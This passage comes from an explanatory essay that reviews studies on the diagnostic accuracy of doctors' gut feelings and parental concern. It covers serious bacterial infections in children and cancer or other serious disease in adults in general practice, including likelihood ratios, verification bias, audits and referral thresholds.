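For *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* (2019), Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 children with fever at the emergency department of the children's hospital in Riga, Latvia. Of these children, 46 had a serious bacterial infection. Parents said the illness was different from earlier ones for 38 of those 46, but also for 67 of the 114 other children whose parents answered. This answer therefore raised the odds of a serious infection by a factor of only 1.4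 (the likelihood ratio).

Two thirds of the parents in Riga were concerned, and concern that common can't distinguish ill children from the rest. Parents who take a child to hospital have usually already decided that the fever is unusual. In general practice, a parent's remark that something is different may well be more informative.

### Adults in Spain and France

The Flemish doctors felt alarm about 3% of the children. The Spanish GPs whom Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues studied felt alarm about 22% of their adult patients. That was 324 alarms in 328 working days, or almost one per GP per day.

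The researchers could follow up 1,385 of the 1,487 patients. Two months after the consultation, 64 of them (4.6%) had a new diagnosis of cancer or another serious disease. The alarm had a sensitivity of 59%, a specificity of 79%, a positive predictive value of 12% and a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The published percentages imply that GPs had felt alarm in 311 cases, and that 38 of those patients had been diagnosed with a serious disease by then.

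By six months, the number of patients with a serious diagnosis had risen to 116. The PPV had risen to 18%, but sensitivity had fallen to 49%, because only about 19 of the 52 new diagnoses were in patients who had caused alarm. Some of the later diseases may not have existed at the time of the consultation, or may have been unrelated to the complaint. Longer follow-up can raise a PPV but not lower it, because an alarm first counted as wrong can later be counted as right, while one counted as right stays right.

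Barais, Fossard and colleagues (2020) used the same questionnaire for patients whose complaints were more worrying from the start. In *Accuracy of the general practitioner’s sense of alarm when confronted with dyspnoea*, 25 French GPs reported on 235 adults with breathlessness (dyspnoea) or chest pain. The researchers phoned the GPs four weeks later for the final diagnoses and classed 48 patients (20%) as having a life-threatening disease.

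| | Life-threatening disease | Other | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 29 | 53 | 82 |
| No alarm | 19 | 134 | 153 |
| Total | 48 | 187 | 235 |

In the French study, the sense of alarm had a sensitivity of about 60%, a specificity of 72% and a positive likelihood ratio of 2.1. Its positive predictive value was 35%, nearly three times the Spanish figure, although an alarm raised the odds of serious disease slightly less than in the Spanish study.

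The alarm appeared more useful for breathlessness (likelihood ratio 2.9) than for chest pain (1.8), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance in a study of 235 patients.

### Suspecting cancer

Cancer studies have produced both the lowest and some of the highest PPVs in general practice. In *Determinants of general practitioner's cancer-related gut feelings*, Donker, Wiersma and colleagues (2016) asked 59 GPs in 44 Dutch practices to fill in a form whenever they had a gut feeling that a patient might have cancer. The GPs returned 366 forms from 2010 to 2013. Three months after each form, the researchers asked the GP for the diagnosis. They learned it for 336 patients, of whom 118 (35%) had cancer.

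The Dutch GPs each reported about one and a half alarms a year, while the Spanish GPs each had almost one a day. Even allowing for the narrower question in the Dutch study, the Dutch GPs probably filled in the form mainly when they were very worried, and forgot or skipped it for weaker feelings.

Some of the GPs also had more to go on than a feeling. In 52 patients the GP had felt a lump, and 48% of these patients had cancer. A lump is a specific indication, so these cases would not count as alarm under the Delphi panel's definition. Patients who worried the GP because they had lost weight or rarely came to the surgery fit the definition better, and about a quarter of them had cancer, which is still a high share.

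Donker and colleagues concede that they may have overestimated the PPV. They collected no forms for patients who caused no alarm, so nobody can calculate sensitivity, specificity or likelihood ratios from their data.

Hjertholm and colleagues, working in Denmark, did record both kinds of patient. Their results appear in a review of the research on cancer by Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer in primary care*. The Danish GPs suspected cancer or another serious disease in 256 of 4,518 patients. Of those 256, 9.8% were diagnosed with such a disease within two months and 16.4% within six months. Only 8 (3.1%) had cancer. Donker and colleagues compare their own 35% with the 16.4%, but the Danish figure includes other serious diseases and has twice the follow-up. The most comparable Danish figure is the 3.1%.

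Aarhus University publicized the two-month result of 10% by comparing it with rectal bleeding, a well-known warning sign. About 5% of patients with rectal bleeding turn out to have colorectal cancer. The comparison makes the GPs look better than a like-for-like one would, because the 10% covers any serious disease and the 5% covers a single cancer. It is still reasonable as evidence that doctors already investigate symptoms with PPVs this low.

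Friedemann Smith and colleagues combined four studies with 17,420 patients. The odds of cancer were 4.24 times as high when the GP had a gut feeling about the patient as when the GP had none (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). This odds ratio compares patients who caused alarm with patients who did not, whereas a likelihood ratio compares the odds after an alarm with the odds before it. The odds ratio is the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by that of no alarm. In the Spanish study this is 2.8 / 0.5 = 5.6, so although the pooled odds ratio of 4.24 is higher than the Spanish likelihood ratio of 2.8, it does not mean that GPs are better at sensing cancer than other serious diseases.

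The four studies' results also differed. I², roughly the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 87%. Leaving out one Danish study reduced I² to zero and raised the odds ratio to 5.43.

Friedemann Smith and colleagues suggest that the outlier differed because its researchers used the term "gut feeling" where the others used "suspicion" or "intuition". The choice of patients seems a better explanation. In *The Danish cancer pathway for patients with serious non-specific symptoms and signs of cancer*, Ingeman, Christensen and colleagues (2015) studied people whom GPs had already referred for urgent investigation, 16.2% of whom had cancer. Even the comparison group had given their GPs some reason for an urgent referral. According to the counts in the review, 24% of patients whose GP recorded a gut feeling on the referral had cancer, compared with 14% of the others.

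Yao, Kaneko and colleagues (2023), in *Gut feeling for the diagnosis of cancer in general practice*, estimated sensitivity and specificity together. Doctors who become alarmed easily catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms, and this method allows for that trade-off between studies. They found a sensitivity of 0.40 (0.28 to 0.53) and a specificity of 0.85 (0.75 to 0.92), which give a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, close to the Spanish and French results. Six studies were eligible, but the researchers could extract data from only four, and none of the six met all the quality criteria.

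### Why the PPV runs from 3% to 55%

The next table lists the studies in order of base rate. The likelihood ratios for the four cancer studies are calculated from the counts in the 2020 review, and the Spanish figures are at two months.

| Patients | Base rate | PPV | Likelihood ratio | Ill patients without an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flemish children who seemed fine | 0.2% | 4% | 25.5 | 4 of 6 |
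| Danish patients, cancer only | 0.7% | 3% | 4.8 | 22 of 30 |
| Norwegian patients, cancer | 1.5% | 4% | 2.6 | 24 of 82 |
| Patients in six countries, abdominal cancer | 2.1% | 6% | 2.9 | 65 of 129 |
| Spanish adults, any serious disease | 4.6% | 12% | 2.8 | 26 of 64 |
| Danish patients already referred, cancer | 16% | 24% | 1.6 | 138 of 207 |
| French adults, breathlessness or chest pain | 20% | 35% | 2.1 | 19 of 48 |
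| Latvian children with fever, in hospital | 28% | 55% | 3.1 | 23 of 46 |

In the table, PPV rises almost consistently with the base rate, but the likelihood ratio does not. If the French GPs had seen patients with the Spanish base rate of 4.6% and their likelihood ratio had stayed at 2.1, their PPV would have been about 9%. Most of the variation in PPV therefore comes from which patients the researchers included. The table omits the Dutch PPV of 35% because its base rate is unknown. That figure is probably due more to GPs reporting only their strongest suspicions than to the choice of patients.

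Researchers also asked different questions. The Spanish and French GPs filled in the long questionnaire, on which agreeing with a single statement can count as an alarm. The Norwegian GPs marked cancer either as possible and needing follow-up or as unlikely. A careful GP might choose the first option without feeling uneasy. In Riga, Urbane and colleagues asked whether the child might have a serious illness, and dropped a separate question about clinical impression because the local doctors found the two concepts confusing. In 21 of the 23 cases where a doctor was rightly alarmed, the child had at least one recognized warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing.

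The definitions of serious illness are just as uneven. The French researchers classed asthma as a life-threatening disease. Thirteen patients in the study had it, and no patient died within the four weeks. The Spanish researchers counted any new serious disease in the records, whether or not it was related to the visit. The Flemish outcome was the strictest and concerned infections that develop within days. This may partly explain why the likelihood ratio there is so much higher, since a doctor can hardly sense a disease that has not yet begun.

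### Looking harder at patients who cause alarm

GPs who feel alarm order more tests, and more tests find more disease. The resulting distortion, called verification bias, affects nearly every study in the table. In Spain, GPs sent 52% of patients who had alarmed them to outpatient clinics within six months, against 32% of those who had reassured them. The figures were 25% against 10% for the emergency department and 31% against 20% for X-rays or other scans. The gap was widest in the Norwegian cancer study, where GPs investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling and 30.6% when they did not.

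Suppose that ten of the roughly 1,074 Spanish patients who had reassured their GPs had a serious disease that was still undiagnosed after two months. The number of ill patients would then be 74 instead of 64, and GPs would have felt alarm about 38 of them. The alarm's sensitivity would be 51% instead of 59%, and its likelihood ratio about 2.5. The PPV would not change, because it depends only on patients who caused alarm. The PPV would be too high if the extra tests found diseases that would never have troubled the patient, which can happen with slow-growing cancers.

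The bias should be small for diseases that soon become obvious. A patient with a heart attack or a child with meningitis will usually reach hospital within days, whatever the first doctor felt. But 12 of the 21 Flemish cases were pneumonia, which counted only if the child went to hospital and an X-ray showed it, so pneumonia that a GP treated at home would not have counted.

Van den Bruel and colleagues acknowledge the problem but answer that the alarm was equally informative among children whose doctors did not refer them at first because they seemed fine. That answer is weak because it depends on the same two children, and at least one of the six in that group did go straight to hospital.

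Treatment can distort the results in the opposite direction. If an alarmed GP prescribes antibiotics and the child recovers at home, the alarm counts as false, even if the antibiotics prevented a serious infection. In Riga, 47 of the 116 children without a confirmed serious infection received antibiotics. Most of them probably had a virus, but nobody can tell how many didn't. Researchers could remove both distortions only by testing and treating patients the same way whatever the doctor felt, which would be unethical when the doctor was alarmed and wasteful when the doctor was reassured.

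### Few cases and willing doctors

The studies included few ill patients: 21 in Flanders, 46 in Riga, 48 in France and 64 in Spain at two months. Only nine of the Spanish patients had cancer, too few to draw conclusions about that disease. The Spanish study fell short of its planned size because 43% of the invited GPs did not take part. The pandemic also began before follow-up ended for a third of its patients, and Spain stopped non-urgent care for several months, which probably delayed some diagnoses.

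Doctors who volunteer for a study of gut feelings may not resemble their colleagues. Barais and colleagues recruited GPs who supervised trainees for the university in Brest. Sixty-four agreed to take part, but only 25 enrolled any patients, despite personal phone calls and a payment of €220. The Riga study included only 3.5% of the eligible children. Parents who were waiting for blood results had more time for the questionnaire, so the researchers enrolled few of the children who went home quickly.

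Taking part in the study may also have made the GPs more suspicious, because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues suspect this happened, and it would help explain why the Spanish GPs had so many alarms. If the extra suspicion mostly produced false alarms, GPs in everyday practice would have a lower sensitivity and a higher PPV than the study found.

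Research since 2024 has not settled these questions. *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* (Tans, Struyf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 studies, all from emergency departments. Of the 79 signs examined, the doctor's diagnosis before test results had the highest likelihood ratio, at 24.6 for a blocked bowel. But that figure came from a single study, and the doctors had named a disease after examining the patient, which is closer to a clinical impression than to an alarm.

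In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Determinants of GPs' Gut Feelings regarding Dyspnea and/or Chest Pain*, Elbi, Yokus and colleagues describe a plan to repeat the French study in several countries. Their conference abstract gives no data but states that the study will demonstrate the predictive value of gut feelings. A larger study would be welcome, but that conclusion is premature without results.

### When the doctor feels no alarm

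The last column of the table is the most worrying. In the four cancer studies together, GPs had recorded no gut feeling about 249 of the 448 patients with cancer, or 56%. Without the study of patients already referred, the figure is 111 of 241, or 46%. *Diagnosing pancreatic cancer in general practice*, a Danish study, started with patients who had the disease. Among the 259 who had gone to their GP with symptoms, the GP at first suspected cancer in 32.7%, another serious illness in 34.7% and neither in 32.6%. Patients suspected of another serious illness may have done nearly as well as those suspected of cancer, since their GP would usually have investigated too.

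Serious disease is less likely when the GP feels no alarm. With no alarm, its probability fell from 4.6% to 2.4% in Spain and from 20% to 12% in France. For cancer, Yao and colleagues' figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for no alarm, so a patient with a 1% chance of cancer still has a 0.7% chance. The negative predictive values of 98% or more in some of these studies are mostly due to the low base rate.

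Doctors who felt no alarm about an ill patient had not always missed the illness, though. In Flanders, eight seriously ill children caused no alarm, but doctors sent three of them to hospital at the first visit. Another was a feverish two-year-old whose doctor correctly suspected a kidney infection without feeling alarmed. This fits the Delphi panel's account, in which alarm fades as the diagnosis becomes clear. A doctor may feel no alarm because the patient seems well, because the doctor already knows what is wrong, or because the doctor has noticed nothing.

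Positive reassurance may be more informative than the absence of alarm. The doctors in Riga separately recorded whether they felt a child had an illness that would pass by itself. Of the 46 children who gave them this feeling, 2 (4%) had a serious infection, compared with 28% of all the children in the study. If no doctor reported both alarm and reassurance about the same child, about 74 children prompted neither feeling. Of these, 21 had a serious infection, which is also 28%. On these small numbers, having neither feeling was no guide to a child's risk.

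The Spanish GPs felt reassured about roughly three quarters of their patients, far more often than the doctors in Riga. A feeling of reassurance only halved the likelihood of serious disease, and Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues conclude that it does little to rule such disease out. These results support the rule of one GP in the Dutch discussion groups, who would refer a patient because of a bad feeling but never cancelled a referral because of a good one. If the Spanish GPs had not investigated the patients they felt reassured about, they would have missed 26 of the 64 patients who received a serious diagnosis within two months.

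## Knowing whose alarms to trust and keeping them accurate

The accuracy figures so far are averages over many doctors, and a rule based on them would give every doctor's alarm the same weight. Many GPs would object that an experienced doctor's unease deserves more weight than a new doctor's. The results of two studies that compared doctors by experience seem to conflict on this point.

In the Dutch cancer study, Donker and colleagues found that among patients who alarmed GPs with more than 15 years' practice, 51 of 119 (43%) had cancer, compared with 30 of 116 (26%) for GPs with less practice. In Flanders, Van den Bruel and colleagues found that experienced doctors' alarms about children were no more accurate than those of less experienced doctors. When a child seemed fine, each extra year of practice lowered the odds that a doctor felt alarmed by about 5%, which would leave roughly a third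 of the original odds after 20 years.

### Old hands and newcomers

Donker and colleagues knew the experience of only 25 of their 59 GPs. The ten less experienced GPs reported on an average of about 12 patients each, and the other fifteen on about 8. Some GPs returned a single form and one returned about 60, so one doctor could account for half of the less experienced group's patients.

More of the GPs gave their age, and the result was similar: 43% of alarms were right among GPs over 50 and 27% among the others. After adjustment for the patient's age and some common triggers, the odds of a correct alarm rose by about 3% for each year of the GP's age. The abstract describes this as a 3% rise in the PPV, which is easy to misread as three percentage points a year. Ten more years would raise a PPV of 27% to about 33%. After the researchers also allowed for differences between individual GPs,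 the effect of age was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09).

A higher PPV also doesn't prove that a doctor is more perceptive, because a GP who reports only strong alarms will have a higher PPV and may miss more cancers. The experienced GPs did report fewer patients each, but nobody knows how many cancers they missed.

The Flemish result is no firmer, because only 21 children had a serious infection, too few to show whether senior doctors did better than junior ones.

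Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors feel fewer separate alarms because they have absorbed the cues into their ordinary assessment. A new doctor may feel vaguely uneasy about a child who won't laugh, while a senior one counts this as a sign of illness. Donker and colleagues propose much the same for cancer. If they are right, the two studies may not conflict. The Flemish 5% covers only alarms about children the doctor had assessed as not seriously ill, so it would exclude cues the doctor had learned to name. The Dutch GPs reported gut feelings whether or not the patient had symptoms, so their figure would include those cues, which would raise the PPV.

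Neither team tested this explanation. If it is true, senior doctors' clinical impressions should be more accurate too. But doctors could also feel fewer alarms because they have grown complacent, in which case they would miss more ill children.

The dispute matters less than it seems for a rule about alarms. A PPV of 26% is still far above 5%, the level at which some researchers call a cancer symptom highly predictive. A rule that accepted alarms only from GPs with more than 15 years' practice would have left out 30 of the 81 cancers in this comparison.

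*GPs' use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk* (Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 19 GPs in Oxfordshire who had referred a patient at least partly on a gut feeling. Many, including some who had qualified only a year or two earlier, believed that gut feelings become more reliable with practice. They also thought that gut feelings require empathy and good observation, which do not simply come with years of practice. The researchers therefore doubt that anyone could say how much experience is enough.

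### Patients the doctor has known for years

GPs often say they notice a change because they know the patient. One of the Oxfordshire GPs had a patient with several abnormal test results, each of which could have had an innocent explanation. The GP became uneasy because the patient had previously been very independent, and rightly suspected cancer.

In the Dutch study, 41% of alarms were right when the GP had known the patient for more than ten years, compared with 28% otherwise. But GPs and patients who have known each other that long are probably older, and Donker and colleagues left length of acquaintance out of their adjusted analysis because it was correlated with the GP's age. They also asked how well the GP knew the patient. Alarms were right 26% of the time for patients the GP did not know well, 47% for those known a little, 30% for those known quite well and 40% for those known very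 well. These figures don't rise steadily, as they should if familiarity itself made alarms more accurate.

Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues found that Spanish GPs felt alarm about 22.3% of the patients they knew and the same share of those they did not. The alarms could still differ in accuracy between the two groups, because familiarity can prevent an alarm as well as cause one. Another Oxfordshire GP pointed out that coughing up blood might be normal for a patient who has done it for a long time. If knowing patients adds some correct alarms and prevents as many false ones, the frequency stays the same while accuracy improves. The Spanish researchers did not report accuracy separately for familiar patients, and with 64 serious diagnoses at two months they could hardly have measured a difference.

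*Patient–physician relationship and use of gut feeling in cancer diagnosis* (Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed newly diagnosed Danish cancer patients and their GPs. According to *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, this was the only study in which GPs relied less on gut feelings when they knew the patient well. Perhaps these GPs could say what had changed in the patient, so they no longer thought of their suspicion as a gut feeling. Because every patient in the survey had cancer, it cannot show how many false alarms familiarity prevents.

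### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Years of practice do not teach everybody equally well. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgement, and Klein for research on experts such as fire commanders who decide well under pressure. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. They also agreed that it requires work with cues that reliably go with what happens next, even if the expert cannot name them, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

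Confidence can't replace these conditions because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, a trained intuition and a mistaken one feel the same to the person who has them. They add that professionals can be skilled at one task and poor at a related one, so a GP's alarms might be reliable for feverish children but not for cancer.

Kahneman and Klein think that medicine has fairly regular cues. This seems right for serious infections in children, which may cause drowsiness or fast breathing. The cues for cancer are weaker. In the Dutch study, no trigger clearly separated true alarms from false ones after adjustment.

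GPs get worse feedback. A GP will probably hear within days if a child turns out to have a serious infection, but cancer can take months to diagnose, and a GP sees few cases. The 155 GPs in the Spanish study had only nine cancer cases between them. A GP who refers a patient will normally get a letter from the specialist, but a patient who caused no alarm may go to another doctor or straight to an emergency department. If the GP hears nothing, the patient may have recovered or been diagnosed elsewhere.

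GPs get plenty of practice with patients who are not seriously ill. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research on chest pain and on children's behavioural problems in which gut feelings depended more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the disease. A GP can therefore learn to notice that a patient is unusual without seeing many cancers. But to learn which unusual patients are ill, GPs need to know what happened to them, and they get too few cancer outcomes for that.

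By this reasoning, experience should improve alarms about children's infections more than alarms about cancer. The Flemish and Dutch results suggest the opposite. The studies are probably too small and too different to refute Kahneman and Klein, but they don't support their argument either.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A GP can make a milder mistake by ordering a scan on a gut feeling, finding a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused trouble, and taking it as proof of good instinct.

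A formula may do better than a doctor when cues are weak, because it uses them consistently, which people find hard. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. But a formula uses only the variables someone has chosen, so it will miss a change in a patient's manner if nobody included it. A clinician's alarm is most useful for the cues that the formula leaves out.

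### Hurry, fear, language and prejudice

A doctor with a well-trained sense of alarm can still have bad days. Fatigue is an obvious possible cause, but Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues recorded workload rather than tiredness. GPs saw slightly fewer patients on days when they felt alarm (25.4 on average, against 26.7), and this difference disappeared after adjustment. Alarm was more strongly linked to visit length. GPs felt it in 27% of visits longer than six minutes and 10% of shorter ones. The researchers think alarm makes visits longer, which is plausible, but GPs in a hurry may also notice less.

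A missed case can change a doctor's gut feelings for years. The Oxfordshire GPs described missed or delayed diagnoses that had altered how they thought about a set of symptoms, and one said, "We make good decisions because we've made bad decisions." That may be true, but these are the doctors' own accounts, and a doctor may not be able to tell whether a missed case has improved their judgment or only made them more fearful. Another GP, qualified for 30 years, said she now investigated more patients than she used to because she feared complaints.

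Language had a clearer effect. Spanish GPs felt alarm in 30% of visits held in a language other than their own and 20% of visits in their own language, and the gap remained after adjustment. A doctor who misses nuances may feel uneasy about the conversation rather than the patient. The researchers did not report accuracy by language, so some of the extra alarms may have been right. Calling an interpreter might be the best first response to such an alarm.

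The evidence on prejudice is limited but mildly reassuring. Spanish GPs felt alarm equally often about women and men, and about patients born in Spain and abroad. But if one group were ill more often, equal rates of alarm would mean that doctors were missing more illness in that group. The Dutch figures are more useful because they include outcomes. About 34% of alarms about women were right, compared with 36% of those about men. These figures still don't show whether GPs missed more cancers in one sex than in the other.

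### Telling doctors what happened

The simplest remedy is to tell doctors how their patients fared. Donker and colleagues had GPs report each patient's diagnosis, and suspect that a side effect was to make the GPs more aware of how accurate their feelings were. They did not compare the GPs' earlier alarms with their later ones, so nobody knows whether accuracy improved. A Norwegian GP quoted in the review of cancer studies also listed feedback on referred patients among the sources of gut feeling.

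GPs who get feedback only on their alarms learn which ones were false but never hear about the patients who should have alarmed them, so they would probably come to feel alarm less often. A practice could correct this by listing its new serious diagnoses every month and checking what the GP had recorded at each patient's last few visits.

### Putting the feeling into words

Van den Bruel and colleagues expect doctors to improve if they reflect on where an alarm came from, although they did not test this. One way to reflect this way is the point-by-point comparison that Isoda and colleagues recommend, which has five headings whose initials spell DATES.

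| Heading | What the doctor checks | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | Is a finding more or less severe than the disease would make it? | Neck pain too severe for whiplash: a deep abscess |
| Abandoned | Has the doctor dismissed a finding as irrelevant? | A small graze on the leg of a man with fever: scrub typhus, probably from a tick bite |
| Time course | Does the illness develop as the disease normally does? | "Appendicitis" that returned after two months: familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease |
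| Excess | Are there findings that the disease does not explain? | Pneumonia with clouded consciousness and low blood sodium: Legionnaires' disease |
| Shortage | Are findings missing that the disease should produce? | Sudden abdominal pain without signs of perforation or blockage: a ruptured aortic aneurysm |

The idea comes partly from an experiment in which people fit four puzzle pieces together to make a T. After five minutes, the experimenters asked some participants to reflect on their attempts and write down that the task might not be solvable the way they were trying. More of them solved it than in a group that wrote about something irrelevant. Unlike the puzzle, which always has a solution, a patient's odd symptom may mean nothing.

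Isoda and colleagues drew the five headings from their own successes, and every case in their paper ends with a diagnosis. A proper test would also count the patients whom the headings led doctors to test for a disease they did not have. Isoda and colleagues concede that the method takes experience and mental effort that a busy doctor may not have.

GPs can also test their unease by describing it to a colleague. One of the Oxfordshire GPs said that when someone named the worrying features in a practice meeting, colleagues could come to share the unease or dismiss it. This is an easy second opinion, though both doctors can be wrong.

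Doctors should record that they felt alarmed before they try to explain why. A doctor who goes through all five headings first and finds nothing that fits may decide that the alarm was groundless, much as the doctor in the enteritis case dismissed a feeling he could not interpret.

### What drift looks like in an audit

An audit compares each doctor's recorded alarms with what happened to the patients. When alarms are rare, it is nearly useless for judging individuals, because chance alone can produce large differences between them. The Dutch GPs reported about six alarms each in four years. Even if every one of them had a true PPV of 35%, about one in 13 would have no correct alarms among six, and about one in 9 would have four or more.

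Audits are more informative if GPs record every alarm, as in Spain, and pool the results across their practice. In this invented example, the GPs of one practice see 2,000 patients with new complaints a year, 40 of whom are seriously ill. The first row assumes that the GPs' alarms have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%, and the other rows show what happens when the doctors or their patients change.

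| Situation | Alarms | Correct alarms | PPV | Ill patients without an alarm | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 416 | 24 | 6% | 16 | 3.0 |
| GPs more easily alarmed | 616 | 28 | 5% | 12 | 2.3 |
| GPs less easily alarmed | 212 | 16 | 8% | 24 | 4.0 |
| GPs worse at telling ill from well | 408 | 16 | 4% | 24 | 2.0 |
| GPs unchanged, twice as many ill patients | 432 | 48 | 11% | 32 | 3.0 |

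A practice can detect some problems earliest by counting alarms every week, since it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. It would notice a sudden rise after a missed case, or a fall during a busy winter, within a month or so. But when GPs become worse at telling ill patients from well ones, the number of alarms hardly changes, and the practice can detect the decline only from patients' outcomes.

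The PPV is an appealing but misleading measure, because it rises when GPs become less easily alarmed, even though they then miss 24 ill patients instead of 16. It also rises with the base rate. An audit therefore has to follow up the patients who caused no alarm as well as those who did, and for the same length of time each year, since a longer follow-up raises the PPV by itself.

The Hawthorne effect can distort an audit as well as a study. To limit it, Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues suggest assuring doctors that nobody is judging their performance, collecting data over a long period and discarding the first batch. A practice that rewarded a high PPV would give its GPs a reason to stop recording weak alarms, and the audit figures would then look the same as if the GPs had become less easily alarmed.

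## Choosing what an alarm sets off

A practice that knows how accurate its GPs' alarms are still has to decide what a GP must do after having one. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that a doctor who has a gut feeling about a sick child should be required to examine the child fully and carefully, ask a more experienced clinician for advice (by referral if necessary) and give the parent carefully worded safety-netting advice.

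A full examination can find something new even when the doctor has only just examined the child, because consultations are short and the doctor may not have counted the child's breaths or looked at all of the skin. If the full examination is normal, the doctor should still ask for advice and warn the parent. In the Flemish study, the likelihood ratio of 25.5 came from children who had seemed fine when the doctor examined them, so a normal examination is a poor reason to drop an alarm.

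Asking for advice is a form of escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more expertise, better tests or more authority. A newly qualified GP can often ask a colleague down the corridor. For a GP who has worked alone for thirty years, the only more experienced person to ask about a child may be a hospital paediatrician, who can't examine the child over the phone and may well want to see them in person. Asking for advice then comes close to referring the child.

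Van den Bruel and colleagues warn that referring every child about whom an inexperienced clinician has a gut feeling could cause many unnecessary visits to emergency departments. Sending every child who alarmed the Flemish doctors to hospital would have meant 107 unnecessary visits for 13 serious infections. Judging whether that is too many requires a threshold, and England has an official one for cancer.

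### The 3% threshold

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends urgent access to specialist care and further tests when the chance of cancer is at least 3%. At 3%, specialists see about 32 patients without cancer for every patient who has it.

Yao and colleagues calculated how common cancer must be before a GP's alarm reaches that PPV, using their pooled sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.85. Let p be the base rate, here the share of patients with symptoms who have cancer. Correct alarms then make up 0.40p of all patients, and false alarms make up 0.15(1 − p), so:

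PPV = 0.40p / (0.40p + 0.15(1 − p))

With a PPV of 0.03, this becomes:

0.40p = 0.03 × (0.25p + 0.15)

0.3925p = 0.0045

p = 0.0115

The base rate therefore has to be about 1.15%. Of 10,000 patients, 115 would have cancer, and GPs would feel alarm about 46 of them. They would also feel alarm about 1,483 of the 9,885 patients without cancer, so 46 of their 1,529 alarms, or 3%, would be about patients with cancer.

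The same calculation works for other steps. A blood test is less burdensome than an urgent referral, so a lower PPV could justify it. The table shows the base rate at which an alarm of this accuracy reaches each PPV.

| PPV required | False alarms for each correct one | Base rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 0.8% |
| 3% | 32 | 1.15% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.0% |

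The required base rate of 1.15% is imprecise. It would be 2.7% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the bottom of their confidence intervals (0.28 and 0.75), and 0.5% if both were at the top (0.53 and 0.92). The Danish GPs in the earlier comparison reached a PPV of 3% for cancer with a base rate of 0.7%, because their alarms had a higher likelihood ratio than the pooled estimate.

It is also unclear whether the cancer rate among an ordinary GP's patients is above or below 1.15%. Groves's upper limit of eight cancers a year would be about 1.15% of 700 patients with possible symptoms, but only 0.4% of 2,000.

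A GP can already refer patients with a well-known warning sign of cancer under the ordinary criteria, so the alarm makes a difference only for the others. Cancer must be rarer among them than in the whole group, which makes a base rate of 1.15% harder to reach. A lower base rate would be enough if alarm were more informative in patients without such a sign, as it seemed to be among the Flemish children who looked well.

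Yao and colleagues conclude that their findings support continuing and expanding the use of gut feelings in referral pathways. That seems fair for the individual patient, but a PPV of 3% doesn't measure how many patients the hospital can see. A GP with 700 such patients a year, eight of them with cancer, would feel alarm about 107 and make two urgent referrals a week, which would find three of the eight cancers.

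By NICE's standard for cancer, the Flemish doctors could have referred every child who alarmed them. Of those children, 11% had a serious infection, and even among the ones who had otherwise seemed fine, 4% did. Van den Bruel and colleagues are still right to be more cautious about referral. A child with an infection will often be clearly better or worse by the next morning, so a GP can learn a lot from a second visit, whereas a GP would learn nothing by seeing a patient with early cancer again so soon. The right threshold for referral depends partly on what else the GP could do.

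### Cancer pathways that accept a gut feeling

An urgent cancer referral usually goes to specialists in one part of the body, so the GP has to suspect a particular cancer. That is difficult when the patient's only symptoms are tiredness and weight loss. According to *Attributing non-specific symptoms to cancer in general practice* (Langue, Pinker and colleagues, 2025), 22% of cancer patients have non-specific symptoms like these. But one in four GP patients reports fatigue, so GPs cannot refer everyone who is tired. In the Norwegian cancer study, GPs suspected cancer in 10% of cases where they had recorded only fatigue, and in 55% of those with fatigue and at least two warning signs.

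Denmark has a separate pathway for patients with non-specific symptoms, and a GP's gut feeling can be a reason for referral to it. According to *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, gut feeling was the second most common reason for referral. GPs recorded a gut feeling for 287 of the 1,269 patients the review counted (23%), and 69 of those 287 had cancer.

Of the patients the Danish GPs referred, 24% had cancer. This is eight times NICE's threshold of 3%, which suggests that the GPs could have referred patients on weaker feelings. They made about three unnecessary referrals for each cancer, whereas NICE's threshold allows 32. They may have referred so few patients because they reserved the pathway for those who worried them a great deal.

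The Danish GPs rated gut feeling as less important to the referral when patients had clear symptoms of cancer, so it seems to have counted most when it was most needed. When they rated it as a strong influence, cancer was 2.57 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 5.05). The interval is wide, but its lower end is above 1.

England has tried similar pathways, and the Oxfordshire GPs discussed earlier had all used one. They valued gut feelings about patients in what they called the grey area, whose symptoms did not match the guidelines but who worried them anyway.

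None of this proves that the pathways help patients. A patient referred on a gut feeling in March might have developed a clear symptom in April and gone to hospital then. To show a benefit, researchers would have to find that the pathway led to patients being diagnosed earlier or at a more treatable stage. Langue and colleagues found only eight studies of how GPs come to link non-specific symptoms with cancer, and none shows whether GPs in countries with such a pathway, like Denmark and the United Kingdom, think of cancer sooner than GPs elsewhere.

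### One question in a rule for children

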